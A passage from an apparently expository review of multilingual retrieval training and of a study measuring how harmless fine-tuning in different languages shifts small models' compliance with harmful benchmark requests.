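where s is the similarity of two vectors, p⁺ is the passage that answers the query q, the sum runs over p⁺ and a set of wrong passages, and τ is a fixed setting. The loss falls as the right passage moves closer to the query than the others.

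Litschko, Artemova and Plank (2023), in *Boosting Zero-shot Cross-lingual Retrieval by Training on Artificially Code-Switched Data*, found that models trained on English rank passages less well when the query and the passage are in different languages. To fix this, they trained models on text that artificially mixed languages. Do and colleagues (2024) found that mixed training brought different languages closer together but made the model worse at matching a query to the passage that answers it.

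A likely reason is that relevance depends on details. For the query "umbrella repair", the model should rank a guide to mending umbrellas above a list of umbrella shops. If a program replaces "repair" with a vague or wrong foreign word, the model still learns that both texts are about umbrellas, but it learns less about which one answers the query.

Do and colleagues' method, ContrastiveMix, gives each goal its own loss. In outline, this is

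$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{relevance}}(\text{query}, \text{passage}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{alignment}}(\text{English}, \text{mixed})$$

so the model learns relevance separately from the lesson that an English text and its mixed version mean the same thing. The same separation would make sense for refusals, with clean English examples teaching the model what to refuse and mixed versions teaching it only to treat the two forms alike. Multilingual Self-Distillation already works in a similar way, since a teacher that has the English request guides the student's answer in another language.

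Mixing languages in a query can also help a search model without further training. *When Does Mixing Help?* (2026) tested already trained models on mixed queries, including some made by blending the vectors of the same query in two languages. When all the documents were in a single non-English language, English was the best of the tested languages to mix into the query. A developer could try mixing queries before retraining a search model, which could weaken its single-language results.

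### Safety after harmless fine-tuning

Hawkins and colleagues studied how ordinary multilingual training affects refusals. They used a language model to write 1,000 harmless English questions and answers, translated them into eight other languages, and fine-tuned small Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models on one language at a time. They tested 357 models, counting repeated runs and the original models, on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. The requests were in English and in each model's fine-tuning language. The table shows how often the smallest models complied.

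| Model | Fine-tuning language | Complied in English (%) | Complied in the fine-tuning language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | same |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | same |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
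| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2 → 69.8 | same |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

Fine-tuning on the same harmless content made Gemma 3 1B far more compliant with harmful requests in every case, but made Qwen3 0.6B less compliant. Qwen's apparent improvement is probably damage to the model, because it also complied less with harmless requests. Training Llama on Hindi raised its compliance in English but lowered it in Hindi.

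Larger models changed less. One of them, Gemma 3 4B, generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English after fine-tuning in other languages. But fine-tuning it in Portuguese quadrupled the number of harmful requests it complied with in Portuguese, so a developer who tested only in English would have wrongly concluded that the model had become safer.

Part of the increase in compliance with harmful requests in other languages may come from better comprehension. Compliance usually started lower outside English, and a model that learns to write better Portuguese can also give more usable answers to harmful requests in Portuguese. Better comprehension can't explain the increases in English, though. General ability doesn't predict the changes, since scores on a short knowledge test sometimes rose and sometimes fell when compliance increased.

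Hawkins and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moved the direction in the models' activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. Training on English usually moved it furthest but often changed compliance least. Smaller shifts from other languages went with more compliance in Llama and more refusals in the larger Gemma and Qwen models. With only nine languages per model, these patterns are suggestive at best.

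The study's main results come from models of at most 4 billion parameters, trained with strong settings. With gentler settings, Gemma 3 1B's compliance in English after English training rose to 44.1% instead of 65.5%. The translations were mostly accurate, but 17% of the sampled Irish ones were wrong.

The training data consisted of single-language examples with no refusals, so the study doesn't show what mixed-language safety training would do. But developers who add harmless mixed-language requests with helpful answers to prevent over-refusal are adding similar data. Refusals in the same training run should counteract the effect. A developer can check this by training a second model on the harmless examples alone and testing both models in every supported language.
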